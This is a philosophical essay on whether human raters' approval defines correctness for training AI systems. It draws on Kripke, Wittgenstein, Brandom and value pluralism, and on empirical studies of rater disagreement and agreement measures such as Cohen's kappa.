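Ideal inquiry might also lead people to different answers. In 1981 Putnam accepted that if ideal conditions could justify both a statement and its denial, we should not think of the statement as true or false. This may be the right result for a disputed joke, but it would be wrong for the bridge, because a definite number of people crossed even if the surviving records support two conflicting estimates equally well.

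### What humans would endorse on reflection

Developers also have a practical reason to care about idealised human judgement. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who is writing in a personal capacity, points out that AI systems will have to apply human concepts to situations that no rater has considered. He argues that these systems need to be good at the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and disposed to do that kind rather than another.

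Carlsmith uses "philosophy" to mean, roughly, working out how a concept applies to unfamiliar cases. People test a general principle against their intuitions about particular cases, then revise whichever seems less secure until the two fit together, a result philosophers call reflective equilibrium. His main example is manipulation. A very capable system could predict how people would react to almost anything it told them, and it would constantly have to decide which ways of influencing them were acceptable. Often it could not just ask them, because the situation might be too complicated for them to understand or there might not be time. The way it put the question might even determine the answer, which would make asking a form of manipulation. This is the chameleon's problem again, because creating the conditions for a judgement would change what people were judging.

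Carlsmith calls this philosophy "human-like" instead of "correct" because he suspects that some of it is specific to humans. He thinks that different kinds of rational beings would probably converge in science and mathematics. But there may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to the question of whether we may use pigs in medical experiments. We may still want AI systems to extend them our way, because it is ours. Carlsmith leaves open that there may be an objectively right way to do philosophy, but he doesn't want his argument to depend on it.

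He also grants that different people might reach different answers after reflection. "Whose version of philosophy?" is then the same sort of question as "aligned to whom?", and he takes no strong position on either, except to assume that the answer is some human or group of humans. Leaving the questions there is sensible when the aim is to make systems safe, because, as he points out, many of the worst things a system could do, such as killing everyone, are easy to recognise as unacceptable without subtle philosophy. But someone who wanted to define correct moral answers by human reflection would have to choose the people who reflect, just as the developer had to choose her forty raters.

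Carlsmith doesn't propose such a definition. He notes that in ethics we can observe which views people come to share, but whether those views are right is a different question. He gives this as a reason philosophical work is hard to evaluate. It is also hard to evaluate on the evidential reading, because nobody can check a moral answer the way they can check whether 7 divides 91.

### Whether moral truths fit together

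Reflection might fail to converge even if the people reflecting had no limitations. Queloz argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that truths about values may not form a single coherent system. He is responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested that models can learn the truth from flawed data because "all the true things are connected in the world".

Queloz agrees that this is so for subjects such as geography. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, and nobody can consistently accept one and deny the other. Such truths are consistent and cohesive, meaning that we can infer some of them from others. A detective relies on both properties when several witnesses have agreed on a false story. Eventually the story conflicts with something she has established independently, and she can reconsider everything the witnesses told her. A model could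 in principle correct its raters in the same way. If they approved both "91 is prime" and "7 × 13 = 91", it could infer that one of the two was a mistake.

Values may not offer that kind of help. Queloz draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who hold that there are many distinct values, that they often conflict, and that no common scale measures them all. Suppose a friend asks what you thought of her terrible play. Honesty gives you a reason to tell her, and kindness gives you a reason not to. You may be right about both reasons, whereas when two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is false, and you should be less confident of both until you find out which. If you tell her the truth, your reason to be kind does not turn out to have been a mistake, and you still regret having hurt her.

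Queloz concludes that it will be harder for a model to generalize from its training data in ethics than in geography, because knowing one moral truth gives little help in working out others. He also thinks that more depends in ethics on the person who has to act, because she must decide what matters most in her situation. Even a system that perfectly predicted which considerations people find relevant could not make that decision for her.

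His argument depends on pluralism, which utilitarians, for example, reject because they measure every value by its contribution to well-being. The conflicts he describes are also not quite contradictions, since "honesty favours telling her" and "kindness favours sparing her" can both be true in a consistent system. The case against cohesion is stronger, because neither statement determines what to do, and if pluralists are right, no general rule does either.

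Pluralism differs from relativism because the pluralist thinks that honesty and kindness both give you reasons, whoever is judging. But pluralism would explain why two thoughtful people with the same facts might never agree on whether to tell the friend the truth about her play. A panel could split over that question without anyone being mistaken, which is impossible when a panel splits over whether 91 is prime.

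## Whether a community's agreement is the source of rules and standards

A panel that calls 91 prime is wrong only because "prime" has a definite meaning, which people gave it. People also invented the plus sign and the word "valid". Someone who defines correct answers by approval can therefore ask the critics of psychologism where standards of correctness come from, if not from what people do. Frege held that the laws of truth do not depend on us, but that doesn't explain how such a law comes to apply to the marks a particular person makes on paper. If people's use of a word gives it its meaning, perhaps their use also settles which answers are right.

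### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke found a hard version of this question in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) and published it in a book of his own in 1982. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, summarises his example. Suppose someone has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Now she works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that by "+" she has always meant plus, and not a function called quus:

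x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done fits both functions. If she meant quus, the answer that agrees with her past use of "+" is 5. The sceptic doesn't seriously believe that she meant quus, but he wants her to name the fact about her that rules it out.

She might say that she learned a rule for adding, which is to count out two heaps, push them together and count the total. But she has only counted a limited number of heaps, so the sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant something odd for heaps larger than any she has counted. Any rule she cites to explain "+" is stated in words, and he can ask what she meant by those words too.

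She might say instead that she is disposed to answer 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three problems with this reply. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to give any answer, even though they have a sum. People also make systematic errors. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 115, and if her dispositions fixed what she meant by "+", 115 would be the right answer for her and she could never add wrongly. Finally, a disposition determines only what she will say, which doesn't answer the sceptic's question about what she should say.

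Kripke concludes that no fact about her, considered on her own, makes it true that she means plus. He then offers, on Wittgenstein's behalf, an account of why we still talk about meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can say that a speaker means green by "green" if we observe often enough that she uses the word as we do. If she usually gives the same sums as the rest of us, we accept that she means plus. If she answers 5, we correct her or conclude that she means something else. Someone considered in isolation has nobody to correct her, so whatever seemed right to her would be right.

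Some readers had already taken Wittgenstein to show that language is necessarily social. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* calls this the "community view" and describes Kripke's book as "definitely unorthodox". Scholars still dispute whether Wittgenstein held anything like the view in Kripke's book. But the argument is interesting even if it isn't Wittgenstein's, and it seems to be just what the definitional reading needs, because it holds that one person's answer is right or wrong only by virtue of a group's agreement.

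### When everybody miscounts

In 1873 William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places. Nobody had a better figure for about seventy years, and in 1937 the Palais de la Découverte, a science museum in Paris, put his digits on a wall. In the 1940s D. F. Ferguson recalculated π and found that Shanks had gone wrong at the 528th place, so the museum had to correct its display.

If agreement made answers right, Shanks's digits of π would have been right until Ferguson persuaded people otherwise, and the value of π would have changed shortly after the war. Someone who holds the community view will object that people had agreed on a method for calculating π, and that Shanks made a mistake in applying it. That is true, but then the method determined the correct digits before anyone had written them down, and everyone who trusted Shanks was wrong about them.

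Crispin Wright went further in 1980, writing that a community has no authority above it and so no standard to meet. If that is right, it is hard to see how a digit of π could have a definite value before somebody works it out.

A larger group also does not remove the problem of systematic error. In 1989 Paul Boghossian gave the example of a cow that looks much like a horse on a dark night. Whatever leads one person to call it a horse would probably mislead everyone else too. The sceptic can also ask the whole community his original question, because human beings have added only a finite number of pairs of numbers, and countless strange functions fit all those sums.

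Kripke anticipated some of this. His proposal is about when we are entitled to say that somebody means plus. He warned readers not to credit Wittgenstein with the theory that the sum of two numbers is, by definition, whatever nearly everyone would answer. That theory would replace the person in the theory about dispositions with a community, and some of the same objections would apply. He added that if everyone agreed on an answer, nobody would feel justified in calling it wrong. But the digits on the museum wall in 1937 were wrong, even though visitors presumably didn't feel justified in saying so.

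Kripke's proposal therefore supports the definitional reading less than it first seemed to. A developer could use it to decide whether a rater understands the word "valid", by comparing the rater's use of the word with other people's, but not to decide whether an argument is valid.

### Agreement in language and agreement in opinions

In section 241 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein has an imagined critic ask whether he is saying that human agreement decides what is true and what is false. He replies that what people *say* is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use, which is "not agreement in opinions but in form of life."

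In section 242 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that people can communicate only if they agree in judgements as well as definitions, strange as that may sound. He admits that this seems to abolish logic but denies that it does, and he compares it with measuring. Describing a way of measuring is different from reporting a result, but we wouldn't call something measuring unless the results were fairly constant.

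Suppose tape measures showed a table to be 80 centimetres long one day and three metres long the next, and measurements of every other object varied as much. There would be no point in talking about centimetres. Tapes give steady results, so people can use them to state a table's length. But people's general agreement in measuring doesn't make this table 80 centimetres long, and everyone who measured it may have misread the tape.

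Raters likewise need to share a meaning of "valid" before their votes can be right or wrong about validity. A developer could test this with easy cases. If raters share a meaning, nearly all of them should accept "All cats are mammals; Tom is a cat; so Tom is a mammal" and reject "Paris is in France; so Tom is a cat". She could also ask them whether an argument is still valid if somebody describes a situation where its premises are true and its conclusion is false.

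If the first wet-street panel passes this test, its members mean what the logicians mean, and the 70% who approved "valid" were wrong by a standard they already accepted. Perhaps they didn't think of a burst pipe. But suppose the developer mentions the pipe, and they reply that it is irrelevant because rain is still the most likely cause. Then they probably mean something like "reasonable guess" by "valid". In that case they haven't made a mistake, but they haven't contradicted the logicians either. The relativist needs one claim that is true for one panel and false for the other, and neither result provides one.

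There may be cases in between, where raters' use of a word is too inconsistent to settle what they mean by it. Wittgenstein doesn't say how much agreement in judgements a shared language requires, and probably no one could give a figure.

He discussed a much larger difference in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. He imagined people who sell wood at a price that depends on the area a pile covers, regardless of its height. We might try to show them they are wrong by taking a small pile and spreading the logs over the ground. They might answer that now it *is* a lot of wood and costs more. Wittgenstein says we would presumably conclude that they don't mean the same as we do by "a lot of wood", and that they have a different system of payment. He then recalls Frege's remark that beings who rejected our laws of logic would suffer from a new kind of madness, and complains that Frege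 never said what this madness would be like.

The complaint is fair, and the example of the wood sellers makes it easier to imagine people who reason very differently without being mad. But the example doesn't show that truth is relative. If the sellers use "a lot" to mean "covering a large area", we can agree with what they say about every pile.

### A norm with nothing underneath it

Richard Kroner denied that every standard must rest on something else. Husserl had argued that every "ought" depends on a truth that isn't itself about what anyone ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kroner accepted this for practical advice. Riders ought to keep control of the horse, for example, because nobody can ride well otherwise. But he thought we count courage as part of being a good warrior because we already hold that warriors ought to be courageous, so we don't derive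 that "ought" from a definition of the good warrior.

Kroner held that the command to think what is true was just as basic and rested on a value. If he was right, someone who asks which social practice makes it binding has misunderstood what kind of norm it is. We might explain how people came to value truth without settling whether they were right to.

This is harder than he made it sound, because his own example suggests the opposite conclusion. Some communities have admired cunning in a warrior more than courage, so it is natural to think that each community sets its own standard. Perhaps communities also decide whether to value truth.

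Suppose a community's agreement is the source of its rules and standards. A club's members can vote to have the oldest member take the chair, and they could have chosen the tallest instead. But they can't make Ann older than Bob by voting, and if they are all wrong about Ann's age, they may put the wrong person in the chair. "Think what is true" is a rule of this kind. It requires people to believe the truth without specifying which claims are true, so a community that adopts it can fail to follow it even when everyone agrees. Relativism about truth therefore doesn't follow from the norm's social origin.

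### Brandom's scorekeepers

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom tries to explain how standards could come from social practice and still allow everyone to be wrong. He compares conversation to a game in which each player keeps score. When somebody makes a claim, the others note what she has committed herself to and whether she is entitled to it.

Say Ann picks a mushroom and tells Bob that it is safe to eat. Bob recognises it as a deadly death cap. He takes Ann to have claimed of a death cap that it is safe to eat, although she would never describe her claim that way. When he keeps score, he distinguishes between what Ann thinks follows from her words and what he thinks really follows. Everyone does this with everyone else's claims, including Ann with Bob's.

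Brandom argues that all these scorekeepers distinguish what is correct from what somebody takes to be correct, even though they disagree about which claims are correct. No scorekeeper's score is privileged, and neither is the majority's. He also objects to talk of a community's verdicts, since only its individual members can assess anything. If all of them think the poisonous mushroom is safe, they are all wrong and may all become ill from eating it.

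Scorekeeping may not explain as much as this. It shows that people *treat* correctness as more than anyone's opinion, but a sceptic will say that Bob's score is still only Bob's opinion of Ann's opinion. Brandom can answer that nobody can step outside all the scorekeeping to compare it with the world, and that Bob is talking about the mushroom, not about his own score. That answer is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the mushroom itself. Social practice explains how Ann's words can be about the mushroom, but she was wrong because of what the mushroom contains.

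### Ratings as sanctions

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* applies Brandom's theory to people's ratings of models. It treats a low rating as a sanction, the kind of penalty people use to hold each other to the rules of a practice. The paper extends the idea to training in which one model evaluates another, and notes that no humans are present there.

Brandom would object that sanctions alone show only which behaviour people encourage. The paper quotes his warning against losing the distinction between "what is done and what is correct". It answers with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between the view of people who follow a rule and the view of someone watching them. In Hart's example, an observer who knows nothing of the rule can predict that cars will probably stop when a traffic light turns red, whereas a driver treats the red light as a reason to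 stop. The paper suggests that a norm may look like a mere disposition from outside the practice and still be a norm for those inside it.

The distinction counts against grounding correctness in ratings. A reward model resembles Hart's observer, because it predicts which answer raters will choose. A conscientious rater is more like the driver. When she considers the wet-street question, she asks whether the conclusion could be false while the premises are true. If she instead asked which answer raters approve, she could rely only on other raters who were asking the same thing.

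The paper also adopts Brandom's account of the word "true", on which to call a claim true is simply to commit oneself to it. This fits badly with a consensus theory. A logician who says it is true that an argument is invalid commits herself to the argument's being invalid. She says nothing about what a community accepts, and she could go on saying it if everyone else disagreed.

Of the views that give standards a social source, this one comes closest to relativism. The paper describes truth in language models as relative to their training data. If each of the two wet-street panels trained a model, and its feedback established what was correct for that model, "valid" would be correct for one model and incorrect for the other. Brandom's theory has no such consequence. The paper accepts Jürgen Habermas's objection that Brandom's claims about how the world is in itself undermine his account of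 discourse. Habermas may be right that the two parts fit together awkwardly. But Brandom's claims about the world are what made it possible for everyone to be wrong about the mushroom, and the paper gives them up.

### Logic as a convention that people enforce

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treat even the rules of argument as social norms in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They call behaviour normative when people encourage it through a widespread, conventional pattern of approval and disapproval. A convention is something people do because others have done it before, such as driving on the left. They describe the rules of logical argument as arbitrary, changeable and dependent on sanctions. On this view, whether one statement justifies another depends on the group. One group may want observations,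 another may accept an intuition, and a third may require a chain of careful inferences.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, explain how a rule could become second nature by modelling a person's mind as something like a language model that continues familiar patterns. Someone who has often gone from "If it's raining, the ground is wet" and "It's raining" to "The ground is wet" will eventually draw that conclusion without effort. Enough repetition would instil a bad rule just as well. They also note that people often fail to infer "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q" in abstract laboratory tasks, but do it readily when arguing with somebody. One would expect this if reasoning were a habit tied to particular situations.

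People may well learn to reason by picking up the rules their community agrees on, but "arbitrary" is too strong a word for those rules. If a whole country switches from driving on the left to driving on the right, traffic flows as well as before. By contrast, if it switched to inferring rain from wet streets, people would wrongly conclude that it was raining whenever a burst pipe wet the street.

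Leibo and colleagues can accept part of this, because they allow that some norms serve a community's goals better than others. In 2024 they gave the example of forecasters, who make more accurate predictions when they practise certain techniques. The 2026 paper adds that scientific communities rely on feedback from the "non-human" world. It also describes a study of expert Hadza bow makers, who didn't understand some of the trade-offs in bow design. Most justified their choices by saying things like "it is the Hadza way" or that the elders had taught them. Their bows nevertheless provide most of the meat they eat. Even if the elders decide how people should make a bow, how well it shoots doesn't depend on their agreement.

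Leibo and colleagues also use "correct" in the ordinary way in their examples. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. In their 2026 paper, they call ten cents incorrect and five cents correct, without adding "in our community". They also say that unspoken norms are no more likely to shift toward sound arguments than toward unsound ones. This could hardly be true if a sound argument were just one that people's norms approved.

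Their theory makes *justification* relative to a group. It would make truth relative too only if they added that a claim is true for a group whenever the group's rules justify it, and they don't. They say only that it isn't helpful to think of our own rules as having some deeper status that lets us declare claims true. People can follow their group's rules perfectly and still believe something false, as visitors to the Palais de la Découverte did.

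The 2024 paper mentions a study in which many groups agreed that chatbots should give priority to factuality. Leibo and colleagues suspect that the agreement was shallower than it looked, because the groups would presumably have disagreed about which statements are facts, such as who won the US election in 2020. That seems likely. But if the groups mean the same thing by "won", they agree on a rule and disagree about a fact, like the club members who disagree about Ann's age, and at least one group is wrong about the election.

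### Giving a model truth as its standard

People can also set standards for the things they make. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) use this idea to ask whether language models have beliefs. They hold that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, though some other ways of representing the world can be false without being defective. Someone who wrongly believes she is the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, even if the belief makes her more confident in the kitchen, but she could imagine being the head chef without making one.

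Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no such standard. Its internal states have the job of improving its predictions, and a false picture of the world that did so would do that job perfectly well. So even if those states represent the world, they aren't beliefs. Human feedback can change this, because raters can reward truthful answers. The internal states then acquire the job of helping the model say true things, and a false state fails at that job.

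Consistency now matters too, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Text from the internet is full of contradictions, so merely imitating it doesn't require a model to be consistent. A model trained on the choices of both wet-street panels might answer "valid" to one wording of the question and "not valid" to another. These answers may predict what raters approve very well, but if the model's job is to tell the truth, one of them is a failure.

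On this view, human approval helps give the model a standard but doesn't decide which answers meet it. If raters reward a false answer, it is still false, just as a clock set to the wrong time is wrong even though its purpose comes entirely from people. The view therefore doesn't imply that truth is relative or that human approval defines correctness.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explained what it takes for a model to have truth as its standard. Feedback might connect the model only to what raters *believe* to be true, they concede, just as a camera might connect it only to how things look. Much depends on what determines the model's job. If the makers' intentions do, then a developer who wants true answers but hires careless raters has built a model that does its job badly. If the job is whatever training rewarded, then the first panel's model has the job of answering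 "valid" and does it very well. The two accounts also imply different jobs for InstructGPT, whose developers said they really cared about truthfulness but told raters to put helpfulness first when collecting the training data.

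## How far raters disagree, and what their disagreement shows

Studies of raters can test the first half of step (4), that groups of raters approve incompatible answers. Researchers can easily count how often two raters choose different answers, but it is harder to find out whether they contradicted each other, and harder still to find out whether either was mistaken.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose Ann and Bob each judge 100 arguments. They both call 60 of them valid and 20 not valid, and they split on the other 20, with each calling ten of those valid. They agree 80% of the time. But each of them says "valid" to 70 arguments, so they would often agree even if they answered at random at that rate. Both would say "valid" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and "not valid" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), which makes 58%. Cohen's kappa, the best-known measure of agreement, divides their agreement beyond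 chance by the most they could have had:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a common scale, used in *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. Ann and Bob's kappa is below that range.

Kappa can mislead when nearly every item has the same answer. In *ragR* (2026), two raters checked whether retrieved text supported each of 30 statements. One accepted all 30 and the other rejected one, so they agreed on 29. Kappa is still 0, because a rater who accepts everything would be expected to agree with the other on 29 statements by chance. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is about 0.97 for the same verdicts.

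Neither measure shows whether raters are right. If Ann and Bob both wrongly accepted every argument that affirms the consequent and agreed on everything else, their kappa would be 1. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) reports Klaus Krippendorff's distinction between stability (a rater agrees with herself later), reproducibility (raters agree with each other) and accuracy (raters match a standard). Kappa between two raters measures reproducibility. On the definitional reading, the panel's approval is the standard, so accuracy is just agreement with the panel.

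### Which questions divide raters

Raters agree best on narrow factual questions when they have the evidence in front of them. In *ragR*, the two raters agreed on at least 95% of items across all tasks. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), raters agreed on whether a text was stigmatising only 66% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement (AC1) of 0.40. When a new rater joined for the third round, agreement fell to 39%. The new rater found stigma in about 67% of the items, while the two returning raters found it in 30% and 25%.

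But people also disagree widely on some factual questions. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, list medical tasks with very low kappas, including 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer and 0.29 for detecting ischemia, a restricted blood supply, from recordings of brain activity. Whether a patient's blood supply is restricted doesn't depend on what the doctors conclude, so their disagreement shows that the recordings are hard to read.

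Agreement also depends on what researchers ask about the same material. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar pairs of model answers were. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa that can be used with rating scales, was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Two raters' scores for meaning were still within one point of each other on a five-point scale 81.5% of the time, so alpha can be low even when most disagreements are small.

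Step (4) is about groups, but much of the disagreement is between people who would usually count as members of the same group. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system, from 0 to 100. Features of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Traits of the raters, such as education, politics and experience of online abuse, explained about 2%, or 7% when the researchers let the traits interact. Li and colleagues note that their design limited how much traits could explain, because most of the variation was between requests. They also deliberately chose many borderline requests, so people would probably disagree less about ordinary ones. Still, a rater's group is a poor guide to her verdict, which is a problem for anyone who wants to say what is true *for* that group.

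### Error or reasonable difference

Researchers long treated disagreement as noise. For example, a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 estimates each item's true label and each rater's reliability. In the 2010s Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty questioned whether each item had a single true label. *EVADE* (2025) credits Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski with showing in 2019 that disagreements about inference are often systematic. In 2022 Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation", because "disagreement" can suggest that somebody must be wrong.

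The inference items in these studies resemble the wet-street question. A rater reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For the VariErr dataset, four raters labelled 500 such items and explained each label. Two months later they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. A label that its own rater now rejects was probably a mistake, while one that she and the others still accept may be a reasonable alternative.

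In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used this dataset to separate the difficulty of an item from a rater's lasting habits, momentary lapses and own way of interpreting things. They reasoned that if one shared truth lies behind the labels, disagreement should depend mainly on the item, because some items are hard for everybody. If raters have truths of their own, it should depend on who is rating, with some pairs of raters regularly accepting each other's reasoning and others not.

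They concluded that individual truths fit the data better, but their figures make this a close call. The variance due to items was 0.94, about four times the 0.23 due to particular pairs of raters. The largest share, 1.16, came from how strict each rater was when judging labels, and a strict judge need not have a different truth from a lenient one. The study also had only four raters. In their analysis, an "individual truth" is a label that a rater still accepts later, so it could be a repeated mistake.

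Chew and colleagues themselves warn that patterned disagreement "does not, by itself, prove epistemic pluralism". Two raters may side with each other because they share a bad shortcut, such as trusting sentences that use the same words, or experts may side with experts and novices with novices. The two wet-street panels would produce this pattern, because the logicians would accept each other's explanations and reject the first panel's, but the first panel's majority was wrong.

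Asking raters about their disagreements can show that some were only apparent. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a study of toxic comments, raters at first gave exactly the same answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where they considered each other's answers equally correct, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because raters had interpreted the comment differently.

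*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports a similar result for preference data. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two datasets, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. But "error" has a narrow meaning in this research. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) defines it as failing to follow instructions, and separates it from unclear instructions and from items that lack the necessary information, such as one that asks whether it rained but says only that the street is wet. A rater who follows her instructions and concludes that the wet-street argument is valid has made no error in this sense, but she is still wrong about the logic. A low error rate therefore doesn't show that the remaining verdicts are all correct.

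### Raters who contradict themselves

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether raters have real preferences before combining them. The political scientist Philip Converse raised this problem in 1964. He found that on several political issues, people who answered the same survey question months apart gave barely related answers. Many seemed to have no settled opinion, and later researchers suggested that such people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

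Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum. Non-attitudes, at one end, have no opinion behind them and carry no information about what the rater values. Constructed preferences, in the middle, are ones the rater puts together on the spot from whatever strikes her first. Genuine preferences, at the other end, tend to stay the same over time and under different wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues also allow for measurement artifacts, where the rating process goes wrong, for instance because the rater misunderstood the task.

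To tell these apart, they propose asking a rater the same question again later, rewording it, changing the order of the answers, and comparing her verdicts on different items that involve the same value. These checks would not reveal that one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while another always takes it to mean "comforting", because each would be consistent in answering a different question.

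In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater scored identical answers from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. This classification relies on their view of what a person could plausibly care about. They also selected the cases because the scores differed, so the cases do not show how often raters contradict themselves.

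They then compared ratings of three pairs of requests in PluriHarms that they judged equivalent. About 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

Their main finding is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100, but the details support a weaker claim. The 13 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would shift the overall mean by only about half as much. In simulated panels of five, the majority verdict differed from that of panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the panels included only consistent raters, and on 11 prompts when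 they included only inconsistent ones. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably where the 18.6% comes from.

"Inconsistent" also has a special meaning in that analysis. A rater counts as inconsistent if her ratings of requests on one theme, such as self-harm, vary a lot compared with her ratings of randomly chosen requests. But Li and colleagues had chosen requests that ranged from harmless to dangerous. A rater who did her job well, distinguishing a question about preventing self-harm from a request for methods, would give varied ratings on that theme and might count as inconsistent.

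The exact repeats in PRISM are better evidence that raters contradict themselves, and an earlier study gives some idea of how much. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six raters scored some images again after five months. The correlation between a rater's old and new scores was 0.79, compared with 0.67 between different raters. So some of what looks like disagreement between people would appear even if the same person answered twice.

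This creates a particular problem for the definitional reading. Suppose a rater calls the wet-street argument valid on Monday and not valid on Friday, having learned nothing in between. On the evidential reading, she is just unreliable. On the definitional reading, her approval makes answers correct, so the argument was valid on Monday and invalid by Friday.

If a rater calls an argument valid on Monday and invalid on Friday, someone who defines correctness by approval could count only her latest verdict, but it is no better informed than the first. The defender could instead count what she would approve on reflection, but if she has no opinion, reflection would have to create one, and it might create a different one each time. Or the defender could say that the argument was valid for her on Monday and not on Friday. This is consistent, but it means she could never be wrong at the moment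 she judged something. A defender who cares only about the panel's majority can ignore a few raters like her, but not a panel full of them, because its majority could also change between Monday and Friday.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

Perspectivism is the proposal to treat raters' different verdicts as information instead of settling them by majority vote. Basile and colleagues describe a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, developers collect many verdicts on each item but reduce them to one label. In the strong version, they keep all the verdicts for training or testing, so a model might learn that 70% of the first panel chose "valid".

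One argument for perspectivism is practical, since models trained on all the verdicts sometimes make better predictions. Another is about fairness, since a majority vote discards the verdicts of raters who disagree with most of the others. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) that such a rater may know more than the others, for example because she belongs to the community that a comment is about.

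Fleisig and colleagues are sympathetic to perspectivism but describe its difficulties. Developers still have to remove spam and careless work, but under perspectivism they can no longer treat disagreement as a sign of either. One remedy is to include control questions so clear that nobody could reasonably disagree about them. This is sensible, but it assumes that some questions have one right answer. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) concedes that the boundary between those questions and the rest "remains poorly defined". Ghafouri and colleagues add that preserving everyone's preferences is pointless where raters have none.

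In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the labels that developers train and test on. A dataset can contain two labels for one comment without there being two truths about it. If 40 of 100 raters found a joke offensive, for example, it is true for everybody that 40 of them did. Some perspectivists write as if truth itself were plural, as when *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) describes perspectivism as recognising that "ground-truth depends on individual perspectives".

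Basile and colleagues go further and call full objectivity "a mirage" because every judgement depends on its circumstances. This is a claim about judging, and Frege could accept it without giving up his view of truth. Basile and colleagues also object that majority voting fails when most raters get a difficult case wrong and the real experts are a minority. They could not make this objection if each rater's verdict were true for that rater and there were nothing more to get right.

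Other people want diverse raters because they think there is something to get right. In an essay on whose perspectives RLHF reflects, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue that comparing different points of view exposes errors and blind spots. They give the example of primatologists who overlooked females' active role in primate societies until more women entered the field. The females had been active all along, and a wider range of observers helped people notice.

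### From disagreement to relativism

Relativism about truth requires disagreements about a single claim in which neither side is mistaken. Many of the disagreements in these studies don't qualify, either because a rater is careless or misinformed and so someone is mistaken, or because a rater has no opinion and so hasn't reached a verdict.

Raters who answer different questions are judging different claims. Fleisig and colleagues report an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on that description. People were less likely to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the relevant features, perhaps because breaking a code has consequences for the wearer. Someone who compared only the labels might think the two groups disagreed about the clothes.

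This leaves careful people who understand each other, know the same facts and still differ over a question of value. One of the requests that divided raters most in PluriHarms was a question about which objects the academic literature mentions most often in reports of self-harm. One rater may have thought mainly of researchers who need the information, and another of people who might misuse it. Relativism would explain why neither seems to have made a mistake. But one of them may be wrong in a way nobody can demonstrate, or each may only be reporting her own attitude. They may also be weighing two real values that have no common scale, as Queloz's pluralists would expect. All these explanations fit the same ratings, so more ratings would not show which is right.

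Some people may also share no standard for settling a dispute. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) gives the example of a biblical creationist and an evolutionary biologist, who would not agree on a neutral way to decide between their accounts of how species arose. It distinguishes this observation from the view that no reality exists independently of observers. The two may never persuade each other, but that doesn't mean species have two histories.

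Persistent disagreement can still give relativism some support if researchers have ruled out other causes of the disagreement. This is most plausible for questions about offence, harm and taste. These studies do not extend that support to logic. Their inference items come closest to logic, and Chew and colleagues found that those items were difficult mainly because they were ambiguous.

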